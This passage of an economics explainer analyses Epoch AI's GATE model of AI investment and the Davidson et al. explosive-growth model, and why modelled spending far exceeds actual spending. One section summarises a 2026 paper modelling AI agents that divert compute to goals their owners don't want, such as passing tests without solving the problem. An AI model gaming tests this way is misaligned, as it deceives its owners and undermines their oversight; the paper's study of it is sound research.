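| Grows by half | $6.98 | $1.28 |
| Doubles | $16.05 | $1.53 |
| Triples | $53.39 | $2.03 |

(The paper's own illustration of the gentler formula seems to be the wrong way round. It has about 70% of the money going to adjustment costs when yearly investment equals the whole stock. The formula gives 27%, and the other 73% becomes new capital.)

Adjustment costs can account for most of the planner's spending on compute. Suppose the world starts with $300 billion of AI hardware, which is in line with one of the estimates of total computing capacity that the paper cites. Suppose also that the planner spends $11 trillion on compute in the first year, or 10% of the model's starting output of $110 trillion. That would buy hardware that ordinarily costs about $470 billion, and the stock would grow 2.3-fold. Without adjustment costs, the same expansion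 would take 0.4% of output.

The default curve looks too steep. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that American AI compute roughly tripled in 2025 even as it got cheaper. A gentler curve could raise or lower the investment share, because the planner would pay less for each chip but would want many more of them.

### Research and its limits

Hardware research improves only new chips, while better software also gets more out of the old ones. Both kinds of research follow the same rule:

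growth in efficiency = constant × (research spending)^0.14 × (efficiency)^(−*φ*) × room left

Because the exponent is only 0.14, large increases in research spending speed up progress only modestly. Ten times the budget speeds up progress by 38%, and a thousand times the budget makes it 2.6 times as fast. In the starting year, $100 billion of hardware research improves chips by 27.5% a year, and $5 billion of software research improves software by 70%.

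The exponent *φ* describes how much harder ideas become to find as technology improves. If research spending grows steadily, efficiency eventually grows 0.14/*φ* times as fast, ignoring the limits below. Epoch AI's online documentation gives this ratio as 5.2 for hardware and 1.25 for software, but the exponents in the paper imply 1.8 and 0.44. The paper's ratios are lower because they account for the part of any extra research money that only raises researchers' pay, and the documentation's don't. The difference matters because a ratio below 1 means software efficiency grows more slowly than research spending.

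"Room left" starts at 1 and falls to zero as efficiency approaches a physical or mathematical limit. Chips can become at most 100,000 times as efficient as in 2025, and software 10,000 times. The model measures progress in multiples, so a hundredfold gain in software uses up half the room, and research then yields half as much as it otherwise would. Epoch AI calls the software limit highly speculative. The heat that computers give off sets another limit, at about a billion times today's computing, which is too high to affect the early years.

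As in Davidson's model, effective compute is the number of operations times software efficiency.

### From compute to automated tasks

In GATE, training determines which tasks AI can do. The model ranks all the tasks in the economy, including physical ones, from easiest to hardest for AI. At the start, AI can do 10% of them. Epoch AI infers this figure mainly from the small share of output that the world has historically spent on computing.

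The share stays at 10% until training compute passes a threshold, and then rises by about 15 percentage points for every tenfold increase:

automated share = 10% + 15% × log10(training compute ÷ threshold)

Full automation takes 10^36.5 operations, a central estimate from Cotra's Bio Anchors. The largest training run at the start used 5 × 10^25. A second setting, the "FLOP gap fraction", determines where automation begins to rise between these two points. Its default of 55% means that automation happens over the last 55% of the distance, measured in orders of magnitude.

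GATE also includes the option Davidson's reviewer asked for, which is to run a smaller AI system for longer on each task. A system run this way can match one trained with about 300 times as much compute, but the hardest tasks then take up to 100,000 times as much compute to run.

Running AI supplies digital workers:

digital workers on a task = compute assigned to the task ÷ compute needed to match one person

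The compute needed to match one person rises a billionfold from the easiest task to the hardest, which takes 10^24 operations a year. The third column of the table gives the hardware cost at 2025 prices for an AI trained enough to do the task without the extra running time.

| Tasks AI can do | Training compute, compared with the start | Hardware for one digital worker on the hardest of these tasks | Output with unlimited digital workers on these tasks |
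|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | below 230 times | 1 cent | 1 |
| 30% | 4,800 times | 50 cents | 1.5 times |
| 50% | 100,000 times | $32 | 2.6 times |
| 70% | 2 million times | $2,000 | 6.1 times |
| 90% | 44 million times | $126,000 | 38 times |
| 100% | 200 million times | $1 million | not limited by human labour |

For the first half of tasks to be automated, a digital worker costs almost nothing to run. Nearly all the expense is in training an AI that can do the work. At 2025 efficiency, the hardware for the training run that completes automation would cost about $10 quadrillion, or some 90 years of world output, if the run took a year. With software at its efficiency limit, the hardware would cost about $1 trillion. The planner therefore has a strong reason to pay for research as well as chips.

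### From automated tasks to output

The last column of the table comes from GATE's description of production. Human and digital workers are interchangeable on any task AI can do, and only people can do the rest. The model combines all tasks into one measure of labour, and then combines labour with other capital:

labour = (average of [work done on each task]^−0.65)^(−1/0.65)

output = constant × labour^0.65 × (other capital)^0.35

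The first −0.65 is the substitution parameter. It corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6, so a task that gets little work holds back all the others. Epoch AI based it on economy-wide estimates of the elasticity, which range from 0.45 to 0.87. In their podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin question whether a single number can describe substitution between every pair of tasks, such as trimming a hedge and driving a bus.

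As AI takes over some tasks, people move to the others. If digital workers are plentiful and other capital stays the same, output rises by a factor of

(90% ÷ share of tasks still left to people)^1.65

Going from 10% to 30% automation leaves people with 70% of tasks instead of 90% and raises output by 51%, or about $57 trillion a year. The calculation leaves out extra machines and buildings, which would add to the gain, and technological progress outside AI, which GATE holds constant.

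The bottleneck weakens as people focus on fewer tasks, so later automation adds far more than early automation. But even the first 20 percentage points of automation are worth over half of current world output.

### How the planner weighs the present against the future

The planner adds up the welfare of everyone, now and later, and gives less weight to later years. Each person's welfare from consuming *c* in a year is

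welfare = (*c*^(1−1.45) − 1) ÷ (1 − 1.45)

The planner discounts future welfare by 5% a year. The 1.45 measures how strongly people prefer smooth consumption. At that value, when someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth only 37% as much to them. That counts against heavy investment, which takes money from relatively poor people today and gives more to much richer people later.

Together the two numbers determine the return an extra dollar of investment must earn:

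required return = 5% + 1.45 × growth of consumption per person

If consumption grows by 3% a year, the planner needs a return of about 9%, but if it grows by 20%, the planner needs 34%. Faster growth therefore makes the planner much more reluctant to give up consumption, and the expected returns on AI must be very high to justify investing a quarter of output in it.

The 5% may already be a little high. Epoch AI bases it on the rates governments use to discount future consumption, which usually include an allowance for people becoming richer. In GATE, the 1.45 covers that separately. With a lower rate, the planner would generally invest more at the start.

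Benzell, by contrast, suspects that the model understates how much people would cut their saving if they expected to be rich soon. People have less reason to save if they expect AI to make almost everything affordable within a few years.

### The shares

Epoch AI and its researchers have published three figures for the default settings that don't all measure the same thing. The June 2025 figures come from *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025).

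| Published | Share of world output | Amount a year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | may exceed 10% | about 50 times the level at the time | Compute capital |
| March 2025 | 20% | nearly $20 trillion | All AI development, from the start |
| June 2025 | 24% | $25 trillion | All AI investment in 2025 |

Only the 20% and 24% figures are AI investment shares as defined at the start. The 10% figure excludes research and is a lower bound, so subtracting it from 20% doesn't give the research share. Neither publication explains why the total rose from 20% to 24% in three months.

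The equations give a rough estimate of how the planner would split spending between compute and research. The planner should fund compute, software research and hardware research until another dollar spent on any of them raises effective compute by the same percentage. If $11 trillion goes to compute in the first year, as in the earlier example, another $1 trillion would raise effective compute by about 2%. Software research gives the same return per extra dollar when its budget is around $4 trillion, almost 900 times its starting level. Hardware research does so at about $2 trillion, if new chips quickly come to make up most of the stock.

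AI investment would then total about $17 trillion, or 16% of output, with a little over a third of it going to research. This calculation covers a single year and ignores that software improvements last while chips wear out, a difference that would favour research. Still, it suggests that research could account for most of the difference between "above 10%" and 20%. Spending that much on research is hard to picture in practice. The model assumes that money can buy any quantity of research, at diminishing returns, but a software research budget of $4 trillion would be about twice what the world spent on all research when Davidson wrote his report.

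Epoch AI charts the later path of investment in the paper and the online tool but does not list yearly shares. The equations imply that research spending must fade as hardware and software approach their limits, because the return on it falls to zero. They also imply that training stops once AI can do every task, since its main purpose in GATE is to extend the list of tasks AI can do. From then on, the planner builds compute almost entirely to run digital workers. Epoch AI warns that the model is likely to predict poorly near and after full automation, when real AI developers might still want to train systems that do things no human can.

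### Why the money comes before the returns

In GATE, the planner spends enormous sums while AI still produces very little, partly because AI can't do any tasks beyond the first 10% until training compute has grown about 230-fold. Spending before that threshold earns almost nothing at the time. The planner can delay this stage but can't avoid it.

Potlogea and Ho explain why automating work sooner is worth so much. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their work would capture much of that value. The world would gain by having a second workforce in addition to the first. If people stopped working and AI did the same jobs, the world would be no richer in total. Wages roughly measure what the existing workforce contributes, so they are a reasonable guide to what a second one would add.

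Suppose some extra spending today would bring full automation forward from year 11 to year 10. The world gains one additional year of automation, worth $50 trillion, ten years from now. At a discount rate of 5%,

$50 trillion ÷ 1.05^10 = $31 trillion

The planner should be willing to pay up to $31 trillion today, or 28% of world output, to save one year. But 5% is the right rate only if consumption isn't growing, so the next table uses GATE's required return for different growth rates.

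| When the extra year of automation comes | Consumption per person doesn't grow | Grows by 3% a year | Grows by 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years from now | $39 trillion | $32 trillion | $21 trillion |
| 10 years from now | $31 trillion | $20 trillion | $8 trillion |
| 20 years from now | $19 trillion | $8 trillion | $1 trillion |

So the value of labour justifies investing a quarter of output only if automation is fairly close and the spending speeds it up. If automation is 20 years away and people are getting richer quickly, bringing it forward by a year is worth about 1% of output. The simple example understates the gain in some ways. In GATE, the benefits start long before full automation, and they can grow well beyond $50 trillion because the planner can run many more digital workers than there are people. But the example also overstates the gain by ignoring the cost of running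 those workers.

According to Epoch AI's announcement, the planner takes much of the money for AI from other capital instead of from consumption. Replacing the machines and buildings that wear out each year takes about $29 trillion, or 27% of output. If the planner skipped this for a year, the capital stock would shrink by 6.5%, but output would fall by only about 2.3%. Postponing ordinary investment can therefore finance AI for a short time with little loss of output. The loss grows as digital workers multiply, because they need machines and buildings to work with.

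### Growth under these shares

With investment on this scale, GATE's economy accelerates almost immediately. Under the default settings, world output grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely. Growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks, and it becomes explosive (over 30% a year) once AI can do somewhere between 50% and 70% of them.

Such numbers follow from the production formula. For example, if automation rises from 10% to 30% over two years and digital workers are plentiful, output grows by 51% over the period, or 23% a year.

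In the scenarios Epoch AI described in its announcement, growth during automation is 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3%, or 6% to 60% a year. Within two decades, the world has enough effective compute to automate most tasks, even when research yields modest returns.

As in Davidson's model, growth pays for more AI investment, which brings more growth. But in GATE, faster growth also raises the planner's required return, which limits the share of output invested in AI.

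### Which assumptions matter most

Epoch AI names four settings as the most important for the model's results: the compute needed for full automation, the FLOP gap fraction, and the returns to hardware and software research. The first two determine how far away the payoff is, and the other two determine how much investment it takes to get there. The present-value table shows why the timing of the payoff should matter so much for the early investment share. With consumption growing by 10% a year, moving the payoff from 5 years away to 20 reduces its present value by more than 90%.

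The preference for smooth consumption should also have a strong effect on the share, though it isn't among the four. The online tool allows values from 1 to 6. If consumption grows by 10% a year, the planner needs a return of 15% when the value is 1 and 65% when it is 6, and few AI projects would return 65%.

Tighter bottlenecks between tasks reduce the gains from automation but leave them large. At a substitution parameter of −5, the harshest setting, going from 10% to 30% automation raises output by 22% instead of 51%. The 22% gain is worth about $24 trillion a year, close to the planner's entire first-year AI investment. Potlogea and Ho report that much tighter bottlenecks usually don't prevent a large acceleration. Together, optional add-ons for investor uncertainty and for research benefits that firms can't capture lower the 2025 share from 24% to about 15%.

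Benzell and Fradkin tried the online tool on their podcast. Reducing the FLOP gap fraction from 55% to 40% delayed the jump in growth from 2027 to 2028. Setting the compute needed for full automation to the maximum of 10^41 still gave growth of 10% in 2030. They found it suspicious that even the most pessimistic setting gave only a few more years of ordinary growth.

The FLOP gap fraction helps explain this. Raising the requirement for full automation from 10^36.5 to 10^41 FLOP increases it about 30,000-fold. The point where automation starts to rise moves only about a hundredfold, because it depends on a fixed fraction of the distance to full automation. A user who believes full automation is extremely far off therefore still gets a model in which partial automation begins fairly soon and yields high returns. The tool would need a separate setting for when the first large gains begin to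 represent someone who expects those to be far away too.

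## Why the GATE model's share is far above actual spending

GATE's planner invests 24% of world output in AI in 2025, about thirty times the share the world is actually investing in 2026. Potlogea and Ho list many possible reasons for the gap and find it hard to say which matters most.

### How much lower the payoff would have to be

GATE probably overstates the cost of building compute quickly, but correcting that could raise or lower the planner's share. Even if GATE's costs are right, investors could expect AI to be quite valuable and still spend as little as they do. The planner keeps buying hardware until the next chip costs as much as it is worth. When the planner spends $11 trillion on compute, as in the previous section's example, hardware that normally costs $1 costs about $71. Investors who valued it at a tenth as much would stop buying when the price reached $7, after spending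 $0.5 trillion. The table extends this reasoning to research, starting from the previous section's rough budget.

| Expected payoff, compared with the planner's | Compute | Research | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | $11 trillion | $6 trillion | 16% |
| Half | $4.3 trillion | $2.7 trillion | 6% |
| A quarter | $1.7 trillion | $1.2 trillion | 3% |
| A tenth | $0.5 trillion | $0.4 trillion | 0.8% |

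This approximation covers a single year, ignores how the planner would change later investment, and starts from 16% instead of 24%. But it suggests that explaining today's spending requires factors that together cut the payoff to about a tenth. Three separate problems that each halved the payoff would nearly be enough.

### Research that rivals can copy

A lab that finds a better way to train AI pays for all of the research, but its rivals may soon copy the method. These benefits to others, which economists call spillovers, can lead companies to do less research than would be best for society. GATE's planner counts all the benefits. The technical paper, *GATE*, warns that this could push the model's results substantially above what a real market would produce.

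The paper therefore includes an optional "R&D wedge", which makes the planner underestimate what research achieves. With a wedge of 10, the planner expects $10 billion of research to accomplish what $1 billion would. It follows its original plan for the whole simulation, even when research turns out better than expected. When Potlogea and Ho tried a wedge of 10, investment in 2025 barely changed.

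The small effect follows largely from GATE's steeply diminishing returns to research, since dividing the money by ten slows expected progress by only 28%. The best research budget then falls by about 31%, which in the example above is a little under 2% of world output. (The formula printed in the paper seems to leave out a division by the wedge. Taken literally, it would make extra research look more rewarding.)

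Developers who kept only a tenth of the value of their research would cut their research budget by over 90%. That would still leave AI investment at around 10% of output, because most of the planner's spending is on compute. But the wedge doesn't apply to training runs, whose benefits can also spill over. If rivals can match a new model within months, competition may push its price down towards the cost of running it, so the developer never recovers the cost of training. Spillovers could therefore explain more of the gap than the wedge implies.

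Racing between firms pushes investment up, while spillovers push it down. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, Fradkin guesses that spillovers have the stronger effect. Benzell is more concerned about waste and would divide GATE's training compute by five, because the leading labs repeat each other's work. Davidson estimates that effective compute in the largest training runs grew about tenfold a year over the past decade. At that rate, the duplication would delay automation by only about eight months.

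### Doubts about how far automation can go

By default, the planner knows how much compute it takes to automate each task and is certain that AI will eventually do them all. A second add-on makes investors unsure whether AI will automate every task. They consider several possible paths for automation, which are identical until each reaches its own ceiling. When AI passes a path's ceiling, they rule that path out.

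In an example from Epoch AI, investors initially see a 50% chance that automation stops at half of all tasks, a 30% chance that it stops at 80%, and a 20% chance that it never stops. Once AI gets past half, they raise the chance of full automation to 45%. (This splits the discarded 50% evenly between the remaining paths. The technical paper's formula splits it in proportion to their original odds, which gives 40%.)

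Potlogea and Ho combined the wedge of 10 with a 50% chance that automation stops at 30% of tasks. This lowered the model's AI investment in 2025 from 24% of output to about 15%. Most of the drop must come from the uncertainty, since the wedge alone had little effect. But 15% of output is over $16 trillion, about 16 times what the world is investing in 2026. By the reasoning behind the table, a drop this large corresponds to a payoff only about 30% lower.

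Uncertainty has a limited effect because even the pessimistic case is very attractive to investors. If AI goes from performing 10% of tasks to 30% and then stops, world output still rises by about half. The add-on assumes that investors are certain of this gain and of the compute it requires, whereas real investors can doubt both. A better test would include the possibility that AI stalls soon after the first 10%, or that the first large gains need a hundred times more compute than expected.

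### Workers who cannot switch tasks

GATE normally assumes that when AI takes over a task, the people who did it move at once to tasks that AI can't do. The third add-on assumes the opposite extreme, that nobody ever changes tasks. The table shows what each assumption implies for output if digital workers are plentiful and other capital stays the same.

| Tasks AI can do | Output if workers move freely | Output if workers never move |
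|---|---|---|
| 10% (start) | 1 | 1 |
| 30% | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 2.6 times | 1.8 times |
| 70% | 6.1 times | 3 times |
| 90% | 38 times | 9 times |

If workers never change jobs, reaching 30% automation raises output by 29% instead of 51%. The actual reduction should be smaller, since many people do eventually change jobs. Even a 29% gain is worth about $31 trillion a year, so slow labour markets could explain some of the gap but not most of it.

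Potlogea and Ho report how this add-on affects growth, but not how it affects the investment share. With all three add-ons switched on, the economy grows by 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, which is about as fast as East Asian economies grew at their peak. Growth still becomes explosive around full automation.

### What the model leaves out

Epoch AI links the high share most directly to the lack of robots in the model. In its announcement of *GATE*, it explains that the model lets software replace people in every task, although physical tasks will probably need extra equipment, and it calls the immediate 20% investment share one of the unrealistic results. In GATE, a digital worker on the easier half of tasks needs at most $32 of computer hardware. Robots that could trim hedges or mine ore would each cost far more, and factories would take years to make enough of them. Fradkin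 compares this delay to the spread of electric cars, which still make up only part of the vehicle fleet.

Benzell supposes for the sake of argument that AI could automate 25% of work without new physical equipment. If automating the rest were too far off to affect investment today, the payoff might fall to about a quarter of what GATE assumes. AI investment would then be around 3% of output.

Companies also need time to put AI to use. Fradkin expects many of them to spend years reorganising before the benefits appear in measured output. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) describes the obstacles in health care, where an AI that reads medical images well still needs regulatory approval, a place in the insurance system and agreement about who is liable for its mistakes. The article cites Census Bureau data showing that fewer than 10% of firms in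 most US sectors had adopted AI.

Under GATE's discounting, a five-year delay lowers the payoff by about a third if consumption per person grows by 3% a year, and by about 60% if it grows by 10%. Combining such a delay with Benzell's 25% would lower the AI investment share to between 0.8% and 1.5%, close to actual spending. These inputs are only illustrative, but they show that fairly ordinary obstacles could account for the whole gap.

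Potlogea and Ho also mention that a company with few competitors might sell fewer digital workers at a higher price, which would reduce the need for chips. They add that investors may expect governments to restrict the use of AI or tax away unusually high profits. Investors may also find it hard to imagine a future very different from the present, or be reluctant to bet against what everyone else believes.

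The model's planner can also raise money without difficulty. Epoch AI puts the world's gross saving at about 27% of output, so investing 24% in AI would use nearly all of it. Real companies have to persuade lenders and shareholders, and the largest AI builders' capital expenditure already exceeds their operating cash flow. Benzell also objects to having one planner decide for a world whose governments disagree about how much to invest and where. He would prefer to let the model's users choose the saving rate.

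### The criticism that GATE is too cautious

Some critics think GATE understates what AI could do. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, considers some of its assumptions fatal because they effectively ignore superhuman AI. He wanted a clearer account of how AI gets better at research as it improves and whether it could speed up building chip factories. GATE also has no separate category for research experiments, which Greenblatt believes use more compute than either training or work for customers. Even the model's 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than the takeoff he considers most likely.

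Potlogea and Ho accept that GATE can't represent a "software intelligence explosion" as people usually imagine it, in which AI rapidly improves its own software without needing many more chips or a much larger economy. In GATE, software can become many times more efficient within a year only if the economy grows at absurd rates, such as more than 1,000% a year. This is because research in the model depends on money, and AI does none of the research.

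GATE also holds technology outside AI constant. Fradkin gives the example of a warehouse that uses AI to decide when to turn the heating on and off. This cuts running costs without replacing any workers, but GATE doesn't include this kind of gain. Epoch AI left out wider technological progress partly because, if AI could speed up all research, growth in the model would often accelerate without limit and the best plan would be hard to compute.

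In his review for Epoch AI, Golub mainly objects that GATE fixes how well people and AI work together, although this will probably change as AI improves. For example, an AI that starts out doing routine work for an expert might later supervise or replace the expert. Such changes could raise or lower the payoff. Epoch AI kept the relationship fixed for simplicity but lists this among the model's limitations. It also acknowledges that GATE leaves out new kinds of work that people might take up as AI takes over the old ones.

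Potlogea and Ho find it somewhat reassuring that criticism of GATE comes from both sides. This may be reasonable for long-run growth, but it doesn't help much with the 2025 investment share. Adding robots and slow adoption to the model would reduce the payoff in the next few years, while adding self-improving software and wider technological progress would probably increase it. Adding only the last two would likely widen the gap with actual spending.

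They also worry that if they keep adding obstacles, they will force the model to produce the answer they want. One way to avoid this would be to fit the model to observed spending, which the technical paper suggests for future work.

### Is the world underinvesting, or is the model wrong?

Whether the world should invest more depends on which of these explanations are right. Spillovers and taxes reduce what investors earn from AI without reducing its value to society, so they suggest that the world invests too little. If the problem is a shortage of robots or slow adoption, the near-term benefits are smaller than GATE assumes, and investors may be right to spend much less than the planner. Potlogea and Ho think the results should make people at least somewhat more inclined to believe that investment is too low.

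GATE's forecast of 23% world growth in 2027 weakens that argument. Even Potlogea and Ho find growth that fast extremely unlikely, and Benzell and Fradkin put the odds at about one in a thousand. But the forecast assumes that the world has been investing at the planner's rate since 2025, so ordinary growth in 2027 wouldn't by itself prove the model wrong.

But Benzell's objection would apply even with unlimited money. He argues that even if AI capable of all non-physical work arrived immediately, the economy would need to automate nearly all of that work by 2027 to grow as fast as the model forecasts. The planner invests a quarter of output largely because the model forecasts rapid growth soon. Doubts about the growth forecast are therefore also reasons to doubt the investment share.

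AI spending has risen toward GATE's share since Epoch AI published the model. The announcement implies that investment in compute was about 0.2% of world output in early 2025. Total AI investment, a somewhat broader measure, is now about 0.8%, and Open's *The $1 Trillion AI Bet* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs forecast of 1.4% by 2028. Investors evidently see more value in AI than they did in early 2025, but the 2028 forecast is still about a seventeenth of GATE's share.

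Higher spending also doesn't prove that the investment will pay off. According to a BIS bulletin, the investment boom is already having large effects, but the size and timing of the productivity gains remain uncertain. GATE gives some reason to think that the world was investing too little in early 2025. It is much less useful for estimating how much more the world should have invested, because its answer depends on near-term growth that its developers don't expect.

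### Harms from AI

GATE's planner also ignores any harm that AI might cause. Potlogea and Ho say that the case for more investment has to be weighed against such harm. Golub mentions biological hazards, political instability and losing control of weapons. Since some of the harm would fall on people outside AI companies, he thinks it isn't obvious that the companies do too little research. He also thinks slowing down could be good for society.

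*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models how such risks could lead to too much investment. In the model, companies give computing capacity to AI agents, which use part of it for something their owners don't want, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem. As the total diverted capacity grows, so does the chance of an event that destroys part of everyone's output. Each company ignores its small contribution to this shared risk when it buys capacity, so together they can buy too much. Under the paper's conditions, a small coordinated cut in AI capacity would then make people better off.

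The result can reverse in an economy with two industries, such as software and consumer devices. More AI in the device industry can make software relatively scarce and raise its price, which gives AI agents in the software industry a stronger reason to do useful work. If total diversion falls as a result, the market may have been investing too little in AI for devices.

The size of the risk is also unclear. Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values, and their central estimates implied relatively little diversion, to which the shared risk added little. In his one-industry model, moving a small amount of money from AI capacity to checking what the agents do can make people better off. This shift would change what the money buys but would not necessarily lower the share of output spent on AI.

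## Fixed investment rates and accelerating growth: the Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek model

In GATE, a planner chooses how much to invest and AI does none of the research. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a 2026 working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), Davidson and colleagues instead let AI do research and assume that fixed fractions of output go into computing hardware and ordinary capital every year. In one of their simulations, AI takes over all software research and 5% of the work everywhere else, and a singularity follows within six years. A singularity here means that growth accelerates so fast that output becomes infinite at a definite date, so the equations stop describing a possible economy.

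In that simulation, 25% of output goes into hardware. This is close to GATE's 24%, but it is an input to the simulation, so it doesn't confirm GATE's result.

### Two feedback loops

People and AI produce goods and services with the help of ordinary capital. They also do three kinds of research, which improve software, chips and general productivity (the technology used in the rest of the economy). Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, a set of slides on an earlier version, write out the equations. The two that matter most for investment are, in words:

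new compute per year = chip quality × hardware investment rate × output − depreciation

AI workers = software quality × compute

In the technological feedback loop, better software and chips supply more AI workers, who improve software and chips further. In the economic feedback loop, higher output pays for more machines and more research, which raise output again. Today's economy has only a weak form of the economic loop, because investment can't add workers.

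### The condition for accelerating growth

Growth keeps accelerating if

fS + 5fH + 0.53fA + fY > 1

Each *f* is the fraction of human work that AI does in one activity: software research (fS), chip research (fH), research on general productivity (fA), and the production of goods and services (fY).

The sum on the left side is the percentage by which a 1% rise in the number of AI workers eventually raises that number again. The added workers improve technology and raise output, and the extra output buys more chips. If the sum is 0.5, each round of increases is half as large as the last and the process fades, but if it is above 1, each round is larger than the last.

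The coefficients reflect the returns to research. A lasting 1% increase in research effort eventually improves chips by about 5%, software by about 1% and general productivity by 0.32%, the same figure Erdil and Besiroglu used. Higher productivity also leads to more ordinary capital, which raises the 0.32 to 0.53. Labour accounts for 60% of output, so 1% more AI workers in production directly add only 0.6% × fY. Extra capital raises that to 1% × fY.

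For the six-year simulation, the condition gives

1 + 5 × 0.05 + 0.53 × 0.05 + 0.05 = 1.33

Software research contributes most of this, but on its own it would only just reach the threshold. The slides cite estimates of its returns from 0.825, for a chess program, to about 1.3 for other software. Putting these into the condition gives:

| Returns to software research | Left side if AI does all software research and nothing else | Left side with 5% elsewhere | Software research AI must do, with 5% elsewhere |
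|---|---|---|---|
| 0.825 | 0.83 | 1.15 | 82% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 67% |
| 1.3 | 1.30 | 1.63 | 52% |

Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson works, reached a similar view in a non-mathematical companion piece, *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate*. The piece gives about a 50% chance that software improvements alone could sustain accelerating AI progress. It gives about 65% for chip technology alone, which seems cautious given a coefficient of 5.

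If AI does the same fraction of work in every activity, 13% is enough to pass the threshold and 8% is enough to double the economy's long-run growth rate, according to *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column for general readers by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues. The column also describes chip research as about ten times as important for explosive growth as production, but the coefficients above make chip research five times as important as production and about ten times as important as general research.

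Passing the threshold doesn't mean that growth takes off soon. Just above it, the column notes, output may take many decades to run away.

### Why the investment rates drop out

Neither investment rate appears in the condition. If output rises by 1%, an economy with a fixed investment rate buys 1% more hardware, whether the rate is 2% or 25%. A higher rate raises the amount of hardware but not this percentage increase, and the strength of the feedback depends on percentage changes.

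The slides show this by collecting the investment rates and other constants into a single multiplier. A version with one variable works the same way:

yearly increase in *X* = *s* × *X*^*p*

Here *X* stands for the whole stock of machines and technology, *s* for the investment rate and other constants, and *p* for the strength of the feedback. The growth rate is *s* × *X*^(*p* − 1). If *p* is below 1, growth slows as *X* gets larger, whatever the value of *s*. If *p* is above 1, growth accelerates and *X* becomes infinite after

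years = 1 ÷ (starting growth rate × (*p* − 1))

With *p* at 1.5 and growth starting at 3% a year, reaching a singularity takes 67 years. Doubling *s* doubles the starting growth rate and cuts the time to 33 years. With *p* at 0.9, no investment rate would produce a singularity.

Below the threshold, a higher hardware investment rate raises output, but growth speeds up only during the transition and then returns to its previous long-run rate. If AI does 8% of the work in every activity, then by the model's equations, doubling the hardware investment rate would eventually give the economy almost six times as many AI workers and about 24% more output.

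### Where 25% and 41% come from

In the simulation, 25% of output goes into hardware and 41% into ordinary capital, which leaves 34% for consumption. The combined investment rate of 66% is about two and a half times the world's saving rate of roughly 27%. Davidson and colleagues call these rates unrealistic.

They get them by assuming that today's economy is on a steady growth path, where the value of each capital stock stays constant relative to output. The required investment then follows from the identity in the first section. For ordinary capital, with a stock worth four years of output, growth of about 3.3% and depreciation of 7%:

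4 × (3.3% + 7%) ≈ 0.41

For hardware, with compute growing by about 40% a year and depreciation of 20%:

0.41 × (40% + 20%) ≈ 0.25

The 0.41 in the second line is the value of the hardware stock divided by yearly output, not the 41% investment rate. On a steady path, the growth rate of compute equals the growth rate of output plus the rate at which chips improve, so better chips must account for nearly 37 percentage points of the 40% growth in compute.

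A hardware stock worth 41% of a year's output is far too large. At the same growth and depreciation rates, even the 2.5% of GDP that American businesses spend on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings would support a stock worth about 4% of a year's output.

The steady-path assumption doesn't fit the present build-out. According to the column, the world's stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022, or more than tripled each year. Compute can grow that fast because the AI investment share is rising from a low level. Once the share stopped rising, growth in compute would have to fall towards the combined growth of output and chip quality.

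### How much the six-year result depends on these rates

The size of the hardware investment rate matters less for timing than how fast it makes the compute stock grow. If both the rate and the starting stock were a tenth as large, the stock would still grow by 40% a year at first. If only the rate were a tenth as large, investment wouldn't cover depreciation, and the stock would at first shrink by 14% a year. Growth accelerates more slowly in the paper's alternative calibration in Appendix C, which uses different investment rates.

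A simplified calculation shows why compute growth matters so much. Suppose AI does all software research, returns are exactly 1, and doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of research. Better software lets each chip do more research, but further improvements become proportionally harder to find. These effects cancel, so the speed of software progress is proportional to the amount of compute. The table starts from the historical trend cited in the column, in which the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by about two thirds a year, a threefold gain in efficiency.

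| Yearly growth of compute | Compute after six years | Yearly gain in software efficiency by then | Years until software is 10,000 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 3 times | 8.4 |
| 10% | 1.8 times | 7 times | 6.2 |
| 40% | 7.5 times | about 4,000 times | 4.0 |

So a singularity in six years requires both full automation of software research and rapid growth in compute. If the stock of chips were fixed, software in this example would keep improving at its present pace.

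The last column reflects GATE's assumption that software can become at most 10,000 times as efficient. The equations in the slides have no such limit. If a limit exists near that level, software progress would end after about four years at 40% compute growth, two years before the singularity. The left side of the condition would then fall from 1.33 to 0.33, and acceleration would stop unless AI had taken over much more work outside software by then.

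Output grows surprisingly little during those four years. The economy would have about 38,000 times as many AI workers, but they could do only 5% of the tasks in production, so output would be about 37% higher if other capital and technology were unchanged. Most of the growth in the six-year simulation therefore has to come near the end, when the AI figures are least believable.

### How much software research AI does now

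Full automation is well beyond what AI companies report. The developer Anthropic published its first regular figures in September, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Soni (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, that the company's model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, collaborated on more than 90%, and worked fully autonomously on none of it.

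The figures use a scale that Epoch AI devised, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that "leading" means AI does most of a task from general instructions while people supervise. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then studied how staff carried them out, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings, so the results depend heavily on Claude's judgement of its own role. (Korinek now works at the Anthropic Institute, though he did the research for the growth model at the University of Virginia.)

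Counting every task that Claude leads as fully automated would put fS at 0.26. With 5% automation elsewhere, the left side of the condition would then be 0.59, or 0.33 if only fully autonomous work counted. Both values are below the threshold, but the share of tasks that Claude leads was under 1% in February. If it kept rising at a similar rate, it would fairly soon pass the 67% needed in the middle row of the earlier table.

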